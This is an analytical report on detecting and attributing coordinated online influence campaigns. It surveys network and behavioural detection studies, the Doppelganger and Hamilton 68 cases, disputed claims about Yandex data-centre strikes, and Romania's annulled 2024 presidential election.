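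The team compared every pair of accounts by what they had retweeted, giving rare messages more weight, as in the second calculation above. To discard chance links, they used a statistical test that compares each link with the account's other links. If an account's similarity is spread at random among 20 links, a given link will carry 30 per cent or more of the total only about once in 900 cases (0.7¹⁹). The test keeps links that are unusually strong for the accounts concerned, even if they are weak compared with the rest of the network.

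A standard algorithm then grouped accounts that had more links with each other than with the rest, and found seven clusters. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data and gives the clusters' sizes.

| Cluster | Accounts | What its members mainly did |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5,213 | Supported the party and Jeremy Corbyn |
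| Conservative | 2,279 | Supported the party, Boris Johnson and Brexit |
| Tactical voters | 2,258 | Urged people to back whoever could beat the local Conservative |
| Scottish National Party | 491 | Supported the party and a new independence referendum |
| Backto60 | 296 | Protested against a later pension age for women born in the 1950s |
| Labour's attackers | 107 | Accused Labour and Corbyn of antisemitism |
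| Loan charge | 101 | Protested against a retrospective tax |

Nizzoli and colleagues then raised the minimum similarity for a link step by step to see which clusters held together. The Labour cluster shrank steadily, while the loan-charge protesters kept nearly all their members even when only the strongest tenth of the network's links remained. The most coordinated groups were small groups of activists and Labour's attackers, not the main parties' supporters.

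A single strict threshold would have hidden most of this. When the team discarded every link with a similarity below 0.9, a value taken from earlier research, only six links remained in the network.

Neither Botometer scores nor the share of accounts that Twitter later suspended changed much with how coordinated the accounts were. Nizzoli and colleagues concluded that coordination and automation are separate. That is very likely true, since people can coordinate by hand, but Botometer's errors are large enough that they could have hidden a real connection. The study also started from the heaviest retweeters, so it left out any operation whose accounts wrote their own posts or retweeted moderately.

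Nizzoli and colleagues' method measures how similar accounts are. They state that it cannot distinguish authentic from inauthentic coordination, and they did not claim that any of the seven clusters was inauthentic.

### Activists, fans and party volunteers

The loan-charge protesters show the main weakness of this approach, which is that activists, fan clubs and party volunteers also agree on messages and post them together, often with more enthusiasm than paid staff.

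Hristakieva and colleagues tried to separate harmless groups from harmful ones by the content of their tweets. They used a program to score how closely the British accounts' tweets resembled articles from propagandistic websites, then checked whether the most coordinated members of each cluster scored highest. Among the Backto60 campaigners, the most coordinated members scored lowest, and the loan-charge protesters had the lowest scores of any cluster. The researchers judged both groups harmless. Propaganda scores rose with coordination among Labour's attackers and, most strongly, among the tactical voters, so the researchers judged these two groups potentially harmful.

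The result for the tactical voters suggests that the program was measuring partisanship. The most coordinated of them shared articles such as one by a lifelong Conservative on why he could not vote for Johnson, and posts that began "I'm voting Labour". These were ordinary election arguments, and tactical voting is a legitimate strategy that people promote openly. The study had no independent list of harmful groups to check the scores against. The program would miss a false persona with a mild tone and might flag an angry but genuine voter.

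*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) trained a classifier on real communities as well as known campaigns. The data covered ten campaigns from Twitter's archive and four sets of genuine accounts: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and random users. The classifier predicted whether a day's activity by a group of accounts came from a campaign. Its F1 score was 98 per cent on later activity by campaigns in its training data, but only 71 per cent on campaigns it had not been trained on, mainly because it wrongly flagged more genuine groups.

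Schoch and colleagues object that no astroturfing campaign imitates members of parliament, whose staff often run their accounts. This is a good reason not to use MPs to estimate a tool's errors among ordinary voters. But MPs and their staff take part in every election debate, so a tool that mistakes them for a foreign operation would be of little use there.

Schoch and colleagues tested their method on a German campaign in which influencers and other users urged people to get vaccinated under the hashtag #allesindenArm. Although participants openly coordinated, they co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as rarely as random users. This supports the claim that people who join a cause voluntarily vary their posts and timing. But this was only one campaign, and it encouraged people to write personal messages. A party that sends its volunteers a slogan to paste would be a much harder test for the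 method.

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* by Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) examines posts about the US presidential election from May and June 2024. It looks for accounts that shared the same links, within and between platforms, and for accounts on the same platform that posted nearly identical text. These criteria flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 channels on Telegram and 25 pages or groups on Facebook.

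On Facebook, the test for similar text flagged 16 accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network that runs its pages openly. On X, the flagged accounts included groups promoting Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York State. Volunteers could have run these groups. The study's strongest sign of less innocent activity was on Telegram, where about 1 per cent of channels posted nearly half of all links to Russian state media. The links alone do not show who runs those channels.

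The text test kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95, then flagged the top 0.5 per cent of accounts by how well connected they were. A cut-off by rank will nearly always flag some accounts, whether or not the data contain a hidden campaign. The team had no list of known campaign accounts in the 2024 data, so they could not calculate how many of the 1,022 flagged accounts were false positives.

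Researchers who inspect a cluster by hand can often clear the obvious cases, as with The Young Turks. But they cannot use public data to tell volunteers who paste a party's text from personas run from one office, because the difference is who controls the accounts.

### Judging what accounts do instead of what they write

Some recent studies model an account's routine behavior rather than the text of its posts. These methods would still work if a campaign rewrote every message, which is useful now that software can do the rewriting.

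Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 whom Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. They measured how often each user started a thread, commented on one, replied to someone or waited, depending on what had just happened. A classifier trained on these habits had a median macro-F1 of 94.9 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for one trained on the users' text. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for trolls and ordinary users. Ordinary users are so numerous that their score must be close to 100, so the score for trolls was probably about 90. If the errors were evenly split, the classifier missed about one troll in ten, and about one in ten of the accounts it flagged belonged to an ordinary user.

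The behavioural classifiers' advantage over the text classifier was greatest early on. Using an account's first three actions, the best behavioural classifier scored 91.4 per cent and the text classifier 74.2 per cent. Trolls often began by opening several threads, while most newcomers started by replying to other people.

Three of the 99 trolls went undetected every time. They spent most of their time replying, and their posts showed no clear sign of a campaign, so either Reddit had misidentified them as trolls or they were cover accounts. The method is also weaker against hijacked accounts. In a simulation where half of an account's history came from its real owner, the behavioural classifier did no better than the text classifier.

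The 99 trolls are also a selective sample. Reddit had named 944 accounts, but the researchers could retrieve no activity for 797 of them, and others had too little to analyse.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an account's habits change over time. It turned each account's history into a string of symbols for posts, replies, reposts and pauses, cut the string into short segments, and compared each segment with the ones before. Most people's habits changed moderately. Bots' habits tended to change either very little or abruptly, and accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways. In some Venezuelan and Ugandan campaigns, however, the accounts' patterns of actions were close to those of ordinary users, perhaps because people ran the accounts by hand.

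High scores can also come from how researchers assemble their data. In *ALETHEIA*, Saeed, King and Huang (2025) reported average F1 scores of about 96 per cent on Reddit and 98 per cent on X for a system based on who replies to, mentions or reposts whom. They built the X network from the trolls' own posts, so ordinary users appeared in it only because a troll had contacted them. This may have made the two groups unrealistically easy to tell apart.

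A more demanding test is to train a model on one platform and use it to look for trolls on another. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, trained models on the times and types of posts by known Twitter operations, then applied them to 96 Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit. The best of these models had an AUC of about 0.94, which means it gave a randomly chosen troll a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary user about 94 per cent of the time. Models trained on the text of posts reached only 0.81 at best. Most of the success came from the time of day of the posts, because the agency's staff kept Moscow office hours on both platforms.

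A model can be good at ranking trolls above ordinary users and still flag too many ordinary users to be useful. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary Reddit users, one version of the model caught 68 per cent of the trolls and another caught 43 per cent. At those rates, in a debate with 100 trolls among 10,000 accounts, the better version would flag 68 trolls and 495 ordinary users. When Tian and Rizoiu applied a cut-off chosen on Reddit to Twitter, the model flagged 99 per cent of ordinary Twitter accounts. The ordinary Reddit users it flagged were mostly people who posted on weekdays, as people with desk jobs might.

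Tian and Rizoiu also looked for groups among 938 public Telegram channels from 2024. They measured whether channels that forwarded the same sources also published their own posts in the same ten-minute periods more often than their weekly routines would explain. A score of 1 means no more often than expected. A group centred on media covering the conflict in Yemen scored 1.39 and another centred on Iranian news agencies scored 1.47, while comparable political channels scored about 1.1. However, a group of cryptocurrency advertisers also scored high, at 1.48.

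News organisations can post at similar times just because they report the same events. To allow for this, Tian and Rizoiu checked whether channels' posting times matched those of their own group more closely than those of similar channels outside it. The Yemeni and Iranian groups showed little difference, which suggests that they were mostly following the same news. The difference was clearer for the advertisers and for a group of channels that promoted one another.

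## Tracing accounts to a sponsor

Matching texts and posting times can show that accounts work together, but not who pays for them. To identify the sponsor, investigators use login records that only the platform holds, public information on the web, and the operators' own files.

### What only a platform can see

A platform records the internet address (IP address) each user connects from, the type of device, the phone number or email behind the account, and the card that paid for any advertising. If fifty accounts that claim to belong to Texans log in from one phone, they almost certainly have the same operator. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, because everyone in an office or university may use the same one.

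Operators can disguise most of these signals, as the Internet Research Agency did by renting American servers. They can also rent phone numbers just long enough to receive a verification code. Payments come closest to identifying someone, but stolen identities and services that pool many customers' money can hide the payer.

Even reliable signals may show only which country a network operates from. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, Renée DiResta (2026) writes that such signals might convince Twitter that a network was operating from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. She helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university team that analysed networks after platforms had removed them.

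Platforms also misattribute accounts. In 2019 Twitter moved 228 accounts out of its Internet Research Agency data because it had come to believe that a Venezuelan network ran them. Outsiders could hardly have caught the error, since Twitter published the accounts' posts but not their login records.

### What anyone can look up

Fake news sites leave more public traces than accounts do. Anyone can look up when a domain (a site's address) was registered and which company hosts the site. *Einflussoperation enttarnt* (2025), by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, lists these details for sites used by the Russian operation Storm-1516. One site carried a false story about Emmanuel Macron buying votes, and another carried a false story about Kamala Harris. The two sites were registered two months apart and had nearly adjacent IP addresses at the same hosting company. Large hosts have many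 thousands of customers, so these details would be weak evidence of a link without the similar stories.

Profiles can also look mass-produced. Miburo's *Are Pro-Russian Bot Swarms Making A Comeback?* describes Twitter accounts that replied to posts about Ukraine with copied text. All were created after 17 January 2022 and had computer-generated faces, many of them children's. Some names did not match the gender of the face, and almost every account gave a different location in Russia. One producer probably made them all, but the locations don't show that it was in Russia, because anyone can enter a Russian town in a profile.

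Working hours and language errors can both fit several countries. Moscow shares its time zone with Minsk, Istanbul and Riyadh, and a missing "the" is as typical of Polish speakers as of Russian ones. An operator can also fake either clue to make somebody else look responsible. A reused image can link two sites or accounts, unless both took it from the same public source.

Code inside web pages is harder to dismiss as evidence. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examined seven news sites in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish. Two of them, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, stated that the US government funded them, without saying which part. Four of the seven contained the same Google Tag Manager identifier as an older site that named US Central Command as its sponsor. Site owners use these identifiers to manage advertising and tracking code. Google's public advertising records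 also showed that General Dynamics Information Technology, the original contractor for an earlier military programme of such sites, was running ads for all seven. DiResta concluded that this linked the company to the sites but did not prove who commissioned or edited them.

### Documents and money

Unlike most login records and web pages, internal documents can show an order or a payment, as they did in the South Korean and Internet Research Agency cases.

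Someone who leaks files may leave out some and forge others. A file is more likely to be authentic if it contains something a forger could not have known, such as the text of a post that had not yet appeared. A contractor may also exaggerate its success in reports to keep a client, so the reports are better evidence of who the client was than of what the work achieved.

Court filings also vary in strength as evidence. To get a warrant to seize a website, American investigators must show a judge probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The website's owner is usually not there to cross-examine the agent who signed the sworn statement supporting the warrant.

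### Combining the evidence

Suppose an investigator starts with a one in five chance that a network is Russian, which is odds of 1 to 4. The accounts keep Moscow office hours and make errors typical of Russian speakers. If each clue is three times as common among Russian networks as among others, the odds become 3 × 3 × 1/4, or 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 per cent. If the investigator also found a bank transfer from a Russian contractor, and such transfers were a hundred times as common among Russian networks, the odds would rise to 225 to 1, above 99 per cent.

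This multiplication works only if the clues are independent. If they are not, it can make a long list of weak clues look far more convincing than it is. A Belarusian firm, for example, would produce both the office hours and the errors. If those two clues always occurred together, the second would add nothing, and the probability without the bank transfer would be 43 per cent.

American intelligence agencies attach "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence to their judgements. These labels describe the quality of the sources and reasoning, while words such as "likely" express probability. An analyst can reasonably have high confidence about which country was responsible, moderate confidence about which firm was involved and low confidence about who gave the order. Press reports often reduce these three judgements to a single claim, such as that Russia was responsible.

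### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian operation, active since 2022, that publishes articles on imitations of well-known news sites. One imitation used the address washingtonpost.pm, as Salina Post (2024) reported. According to the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from DomainTools, an internet security company, Telegram channels with large audiences link to the articles, then short-lived accounts on X post the links in replies under popular political posts. One operation aimed at Americans used about 39 accounts, and others used more than a thousand.

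The operators made tracing difficult by routing links through several intermediate addresses and quickly replacing blocked domains. The operation's news brand, Reliable Recent News, listed a newsroom of apparently invented editors and reporters. Its old domain now hosts an investigation into one of the firms behind the operation, so a correctly identified site may since have changed owners.

In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, and its partner Qurium described cloned websites of at least 17 news outlets. Some of the files pointed to a computer with Russian settings in a Siberian time zone, but the researchers did not name an operator. That December Meta, which had access to its own account records, named two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency.

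In September 2024 the US government seized 32 of the operation's domains. The Justice Department alleged that the two companies and an organisation called ANO Dialog worked under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. The FBI's sworn affidavit supporting the seizure contained internal documents as well as details of domains and accounts, according to Packet Storm's *Russian ‘Doppelganger’ influence campaign exposed through internal documents, seized accounts*. The documents included notes that Ilya Gambashidze, head of the Social Design Agency, made of meetings with Kremlin officials. Pompilio (2024), in *Justice Dept. Disrupts Russian Influence Campaign, Indicts Russian Nationals*, summarises the targets as voters in American and foreign elections, including the 2024 presidential election.

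Journalists separately obtained files from the Social Design Agency, more than 3,000 documents according to onepercentrule's *Weapons of Mass Confusion*. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), a study by the Psychological Defence Research Institute at Lund University in Sweden, used the files to assess the company's capabilities.

| Question | Evidence that did most to settle it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
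| Were the news sites fake? | Their addresses and design, compared with the originals | Conclusive |
| Did they belong together? | Shared methods and web infrastructure | Strong |
| Were the operators Russian? | File details at first, then Meta's records | Suggestive, then strong |
| Did the two firms run it? | Meta's records, the leak and the affidavit | Very strong |
| Did the Presidential Administration direct it? | Internal documents in the affidavit | Strong, but untested at a trial |

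The leak and the affidavit may share some documents, so they may not be independent confirmations. As late as May 2026, DomainTools was more cautious than the prosecutors, calling the chain of command "not fully transparent". It had mainly studied the websites and public reporting, which could show how the operation worked but not who gave the orders.

### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that its creators associated with Russian influence. Some belonged to Russian state media and some were presumed to be bots or trolls, but others belonged to users who merely repeated Russian themes. The creators did not publish the list, so outsiders could not check which were which.

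Reporters nevertheless cited the dashboard as evidence that "Russian bots" were promoting one American controversy after another. Twitter worked out which accounts the dashboard tracked and found that only 36 of the 644 had been registered in Russia. Twitter's staff concluded in internal emails that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". The journalist Matt Taibbi published the emails in January 2023.

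The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had always said some of the accounts were not under Russian control, and blamed careless reporting. Its published explanations did contain that warning. But a user who agreed with Moscow about Syria could be counted together with a state broadcaster, and a rising hashtag might show only what American conservatives were discussing that day. The Alliance's later dashboard tracked accounts openly linked to governments, which avoids the problem but leaves out covert accounts.

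### X's location label

In November 2025 X began to show the country or region where each account is based and how often it has changed its name. Users quickly found that popular accounts with patriotic American names were based in Nigeria, Thailand and Eastern Europe. The public had never had such an easy way to check where the platform's accounts were run from, and the investigators of the Dutch network relied heavily on it.

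The location label also had errors. X soon removed a line showing where an account was created, because the information was unreliable for some older accounts. The label placed the Gaza journalist Motasem Dalloul in Poland, and he filmed himself among ruins to show that he was in Gaza. Travel can change the label, and a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, can make it wrong. X adds a warning when it suspects a VPN, but a careful operator may evade detection.

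Trolls have more reason than honest users to disguise their location, so the location label is more useful for catching careless operators than for clearing anyone. Even a correct label does not identify a sponsor. X pays popular accounts a share of its revenue, so a Nigerian who poses as a Trump supporter may only want the money.

### Did drone strikes silence the bots?

Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest search company, on 8, 9 and 11 October 2026. Social media users soon reported that pro-Russian accounts had gone quiet. In *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*, Allnutt (2026) quoted President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying on 12 October that there was less hate online "because there were fewer bots". Others suggested that the strikes had weakened online support for the German far-right party AfD, or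 might affect the US midterms.

The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, on which automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to almost nothing. The chart was genuine, but Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that it showed requests to websites from verified operators, such as the crawlers that index pages for a search engine. Posts on X or Facebook would not appear in it. According to ReputatioLab's *Yandex touché* (2026), such requests normally make up 99.6 per cent of the web-page traffic from Yandex, so this traffic would have collapsed whether or not trolls had used its servers.

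A chart showing a 56 per cent fall in pro-AfD posts was even less well supported. ReputatioLab traced it to a Chinese forum, where it had appeared without an author or data before a Czech member of the European Parliament shared it. DiResta (2026) pointed out in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that most of the other support consisted of impressions of how social media felt.

Two monitoring groups measured posts instead. LetsData found that the Russia-linked networks it tracks had kept their weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). The Ukrainian group CAT-UA later found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of its five topics on 8 and 11 October (Vivdych, 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*). Both results could be true, since the groups tracked different things. But 11 October was a Sunday,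 when paid accounts tend to post less anyway, and messaging on the other two topics did not fall. A small disruption remains possible, although many networks working for the Kremlin operate outside Russia (Deilmann, 2026, *Gekaufte Mehrheit*).

A power cut could in principle help with attribution. If hundreds of supposedly American accounts had stopped posting within minutes of the strike on one data centre and resumed together when it reopened, that would be good evidence that their software ran there, though it would not identify the customer who rented the servers. Nobody has published a list of accounts that followed this pattern.

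*Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Lithuania's prime minister called for more such strikes to protect elections. Attribution remains disputed in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024 over an online campaign.

### Who can still check

Twitter's public archive of removed networks let outsiders test some of the company's conclusions. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of these networks between 2019 and 2024. Twitter later restricted new releases to approved researchers. On 26 October 2022 it gave them data on six networks aimed at the US midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. Elon Musk bought the company the next day. In 2023 the company, now called X, ended free access to its data and began charging large customers tens of thousands of dollars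 a month. In late August 2026 X announced that it had removed suspected Chinese accounts, its first public takedown in years.

Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Holnburger says that platforms often refuse data requests under the EU's Digital Services Act, and that the procedures are slow and designed for specific projects. Such requests are of little use to someone who wants to check a viral claim within days.

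The American institutions that did this work have also shrunk. Stanford wound down most of the Observatory's work in 2024. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, lost its mandate in December 2024, and in April 2025 the department closed the office that replaced it. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared information with platforms, was disbanded in February 2025.

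Supporters of the closures say such teams helped the government censor Americans. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, released screenshots in 2026 that she said proved the centre's part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the research partnership involved, replied that the centre had sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership forwarded nine to platforms, and she says none of the tips asked for anyone to be censored. She is defending her own work, but the full documents are public. The critics' better argument is that platforms may feel pressure when a tip comes from a government, and the documents do not settle whether they do.

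Much of the checking now falls to journalists, security companies and volunteers such as Trollrensics and Antibot4Navalny.

### Whose operations come to light

These disclosures have also covered networks linked to the West and its partners, though some critics object that they mostly concern Western adversaries, above all Russia, China and Iran. The best example is an August 2022 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika on well over 100 pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The accounts used computer-generated faces and invented news outlets to address people in the Middle East and Central Asia, and some shared links to sites that US Central Command openly sponsored. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military, and the Pentagon reportedly ordered a review of its covert online work. Stanford also analysed networks linked to Saudi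 Arabia and Egypt, both American partners.

These cases show that American researchers and companies sometimes exposed their own side, but not that they looked as hard at it as at other countries. Lee Fang reported in The Intercept in December 2022 that Twitter had granted special privileges to Arabic-language accounts in 2017 at Central Command's request, and had left some of them online for years after they began hiding their ties to the command.

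The strongest evidence is also the most likely to be one-sided, because American prosecutors can seize a Russian contractor's domains and publish its internal documents but have little reason to do the same to the Pentagon's contractors. The newer American sites came to light because Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, identified two of them and DiResta used their code to find the others.

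## Romania 2024: an election annulled over an online campaign

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94 per cent of the vote. Pollsters had put him below 1 per cent at the start of the month, and he had declared a campaign budget of zero. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, largely because of how he had campaigned online. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history.

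### From the first round to the rerun

Elena Lasconi, a centre-right reformist, came second with 19.18 per cent. The Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes. On 28 November the intelligence services reported on the campaign to the Supreme Council of National Defence, which the president chairs. On 2 December the Constitutional Court validated the first round. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the services' notes. On 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative, when some Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off.

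According to *Romania* (2024), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW, the Constitutional Court found that Georgescu had used opaque digital technologies and artificial intelligence in breach of election law, which denied the other candidates an equal chance. The judges also objected to the lack of transparency in his funding.

In March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the Court upheld the ban. George Simion, leader of the hard-right party AUR, won the first round on 4 May with 41 per cent, then lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

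### The intelligence notes

The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), the domestic intelligence agency, gave the most detail about TikTok. Its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes 25,000 accounts linked to Georgescu's campaign that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November.

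The organisers used a Telegram channel, @propagatorcg, to tell subscribers which videos to share, which hashtags and emoji to use, and how to re-record a video so that TikTok would treat it as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on the day of the first round and 5,005 a week later, so most joined too late to help Georgescu in that round.

The SRI also described payments to influencers, some of whom did not label their posts as advertising. A South African company, FA Agency, offered influencers €1,000 to distribute a video. Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who had worked as a programmer for cryptocurrency firms, used the name "bogpr" to give money to TikTok users. TikTok confirmed that he had paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to users who were promoting Georgescu. The SRI put his donations on TikTok at over €1 million but gave no dates, so that figure may include payments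 unrelated to the election.

The SRI did not publish a list of the 25,000 accounts or explain how it had identified them. TikTok gave Romanian officials data on much smaller groups. It found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 on every video. It judged that 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu, and it linked most of the others to real people who supported him voluntarily. Another 83 accounts posted 2,912 comments that combined his name with a fixed string of emoji. Georgescu's official account had written 23 per cent of those comments.

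### The networks TikTok removed

In a series of updates, TikTok (2024) described six covert networks that it had removed that year for targeting Romanians.

| Accounts | Followers | Run from | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 1,781 | Romania | Călin Georgescu |
| 12 | 1,704 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, an independent |
| 21 | 123 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and his National Liberal Party |
| 68 | 2 | Moldova | Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democrats |
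| 4,453 | 8,841 | Turkey | AUR and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu |
| 22 | not given | Romania | Criticism of the government |

The false accounts supported several competing politicians, and the only network devoted mainly to Georgescu had fewer than 2,000 followers in a country with 8.1 million TikTok users. But follower counts understate reach, because TikTok shows videos to people who do not follow the account, and accounts can comment on other people's popular videos. TikTok also had an interest in making the problem look small, because European regulators were investigating the company.

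In January 2025 TikTok announced that it had banned another 22,764 accounts from the network that mainly promoted AUR, bringing the total to 27,217. Their operators posted comments under invented personas. Someone had paid a seller of fake engagement for the work, but TikTok did not know who. The total is close to the SRI's figure of 25,000, but nobody has shown that these were the same accounts, and AUR's candidate was running against Georgescu. Some of the comments may also have concerned the parliamentary election of 1 December.

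### The Liberals' influencers

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns. The SRI had cited that campaign's hashtag, #echilibrușiverticalitate (roughly "balance and integrity"), as an example of indirect support for Georgescu. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data that draws on Snoop's reporting, describes an undisclosed campaign in which influencers promoted an ideal candidate without naming anyone. Supporters of any candidate could therefore present the videos as their own.

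If Snoop was right, the SRI mistook a rival party's advertising for part of Georgescu's campaign. The party may have paid for videos that accidentally helped Georgescu, or someone may have redirected them to help him. Snoop's report does not affect the evidence about Peșchir's payments, which TikTok confirmed.

### Were the accounts coordinated?

Some of the accounts were certainly coordinated. The Telegram instructions are direct evidence of this, and TikTok removed the 78-account network for covert coordination. The evidence of coordination is much weaker for the 25,000 accounts as a whole.

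Each of these accounts had its own IP address, which the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) took as a sign of a carefully hidden network. But thousands of real supporters would also have had their own addresses, so the finding is consistent with either a hidden operator or a genuine movement. The SRI's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) summarises an analysis by TikTok, which found identical messages but no bot farms and no technical traces connecting the devices. TikTok did not think the growth was organic. It described the people involved as "basically coordinated volunteers" and suspected that a skilled marketing company was behind them.

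Volunteers who posted as themselves were neither trolls nor bots, but they may still have broken Romanian law, for example by posting election material without the required identification code.

### Did Russia direct them?

In its second note, the SRI wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the accounts in the TikTok campaign through another communication channel. It did not name Russia as the campaign's sponsor, but RFE/RL reported that the declassified documents showed the service believed Georgescu had Russian backing.

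In December 2024, Romania's Foreign Intelligence Service (SIE) was the only Romanian institution to have explicitly named Russian interference in the 2024 election, according to Romania Insider's *Russia launched cyberattacks against Romania trying to influence electoral process*. The SIE's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes Russia's record of interfering in other countries' elections. That record makes Russian involvement more plausible, but it does not identify who ran these accounts.

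The most concrete link to Russia is a small set of 11 accounts that TikTok removed in November 2024. TikTok associated the accounts, which targeted Romanians and Moldovans, with the Russian state outlet Sputnik. TikTok did not connect them with Georgescu's network.

The SRI also counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and found stolen passwords for election websites on Russian cybercrime platforms. It thought the scale and methods pointed to a state-sponsored attacker, but said it had no clear data on who the attacker was or whether the attacks affected the election. The state telecommunications service said it had blocked every attack it identified, according to Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*. Even proof that Russia attacked the servers would not show that it organised the TikTok campaign.

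Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference" and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. When prosecutors indicted Georgescu in September 2025, the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, still blamed Russia for a broad disinformation campaign around the election. Stiripesurse's *Parliament/CSAT 2024 activity report analysed in defence committees* quotes Mihai Weber, a Social Democratic member of parliament, who later spoke of "state and non-state actors" who had favoured one candidate and said that some of the answers lawmakers received remained classified. The public evidence makes Russian involvement plausible but does not establish that Russia directed the campaign, though the classified material may be stronger.

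### Did they cause the result?

The SRI wrote that the TikTok campaign for Georgescu had "managed to ensure his victory". The only evidence it gave for this was a series of opinion polls, in which he rose from under 1 per cent in early November to 6.2 per cent in mid-November and 10.6 per cent on 20–21 November.

The timing fits, since the accounts became active on 11 November. But many voters decide late, and a candidate who is gaining support for other reasons will also attract more online activity. The last poll, three or four days before the vote, found less than half the support he went on to receive. If pollsters were missing many of his voters then, they may have missed them earlier too, so his rise may have been less sudden than it looked. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024), in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate*, credit other social media platforms and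 paid advertisements as well as TikTok.

Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, some 350,000 more than either Lasconi or Ciolacu, who were almost level. Without the online campaign, he would have missed the run-off only if it had brought him at least 230,000 to 350,000 votes, or roughly a ninth to a sixth of his total, depending on whom those voters would otherwise have chosen. Such an effect would be large, but not impossible for a candidate who had been little known a few weeks earlier.

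The rerun suggests that many of Georgescu's voters had reasons for supporting him beyond a few weeks of videos. Georgescu and Simion together won about 37 per cent in November 2024, and Simion won 41 per cent in May 2025 without Georgescu on the ballot, though some people may have voted for Simion in anger at the annulment. The online campaign could also have moved votes from Simion to Georgescu in November, which would have changed who reached the run-off without changing the total far-right vote.

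### Was the annulment justified?

The best argument for the ruling is that Georgescu declared he had spent nothing, while TikTok confirmed payments of $381,000 to users who promoted him. That discrepancy matters whether or not Russia was involved or any of the accounts were fake. The judges also had little time, because a president who had taken office would have been much harder to remove.

Defenders can also point to unequal treatment. The electoral bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's unmarked campaign material on 20 November, and TikTok confirmed two days later that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The SRI found that Romanians could still see such content on election day. It also claimed that TikTok had not marked his posts as a candidate's, so they spread freely while the platform filtered his rivals' posts. TikTok, however, says it classified every presidential candidate's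 account as political.

Critics object that the Court had validated the same vote four days earlier, and that the new material consisted of intelligence summaries without the underlying data. Romanian election law allows parties and candidates to request an annulment within three days of the vote if fraud has changed the order of the candidates. The judges relied instead on their general constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections, and did not show that fraud had changed the order. They also discarded more than nine million votes, most of them for candidates other than Călin Georgescu. Prosecutors could have pursued the illegal funding without an annulment, though probably too late to affect the run-off.

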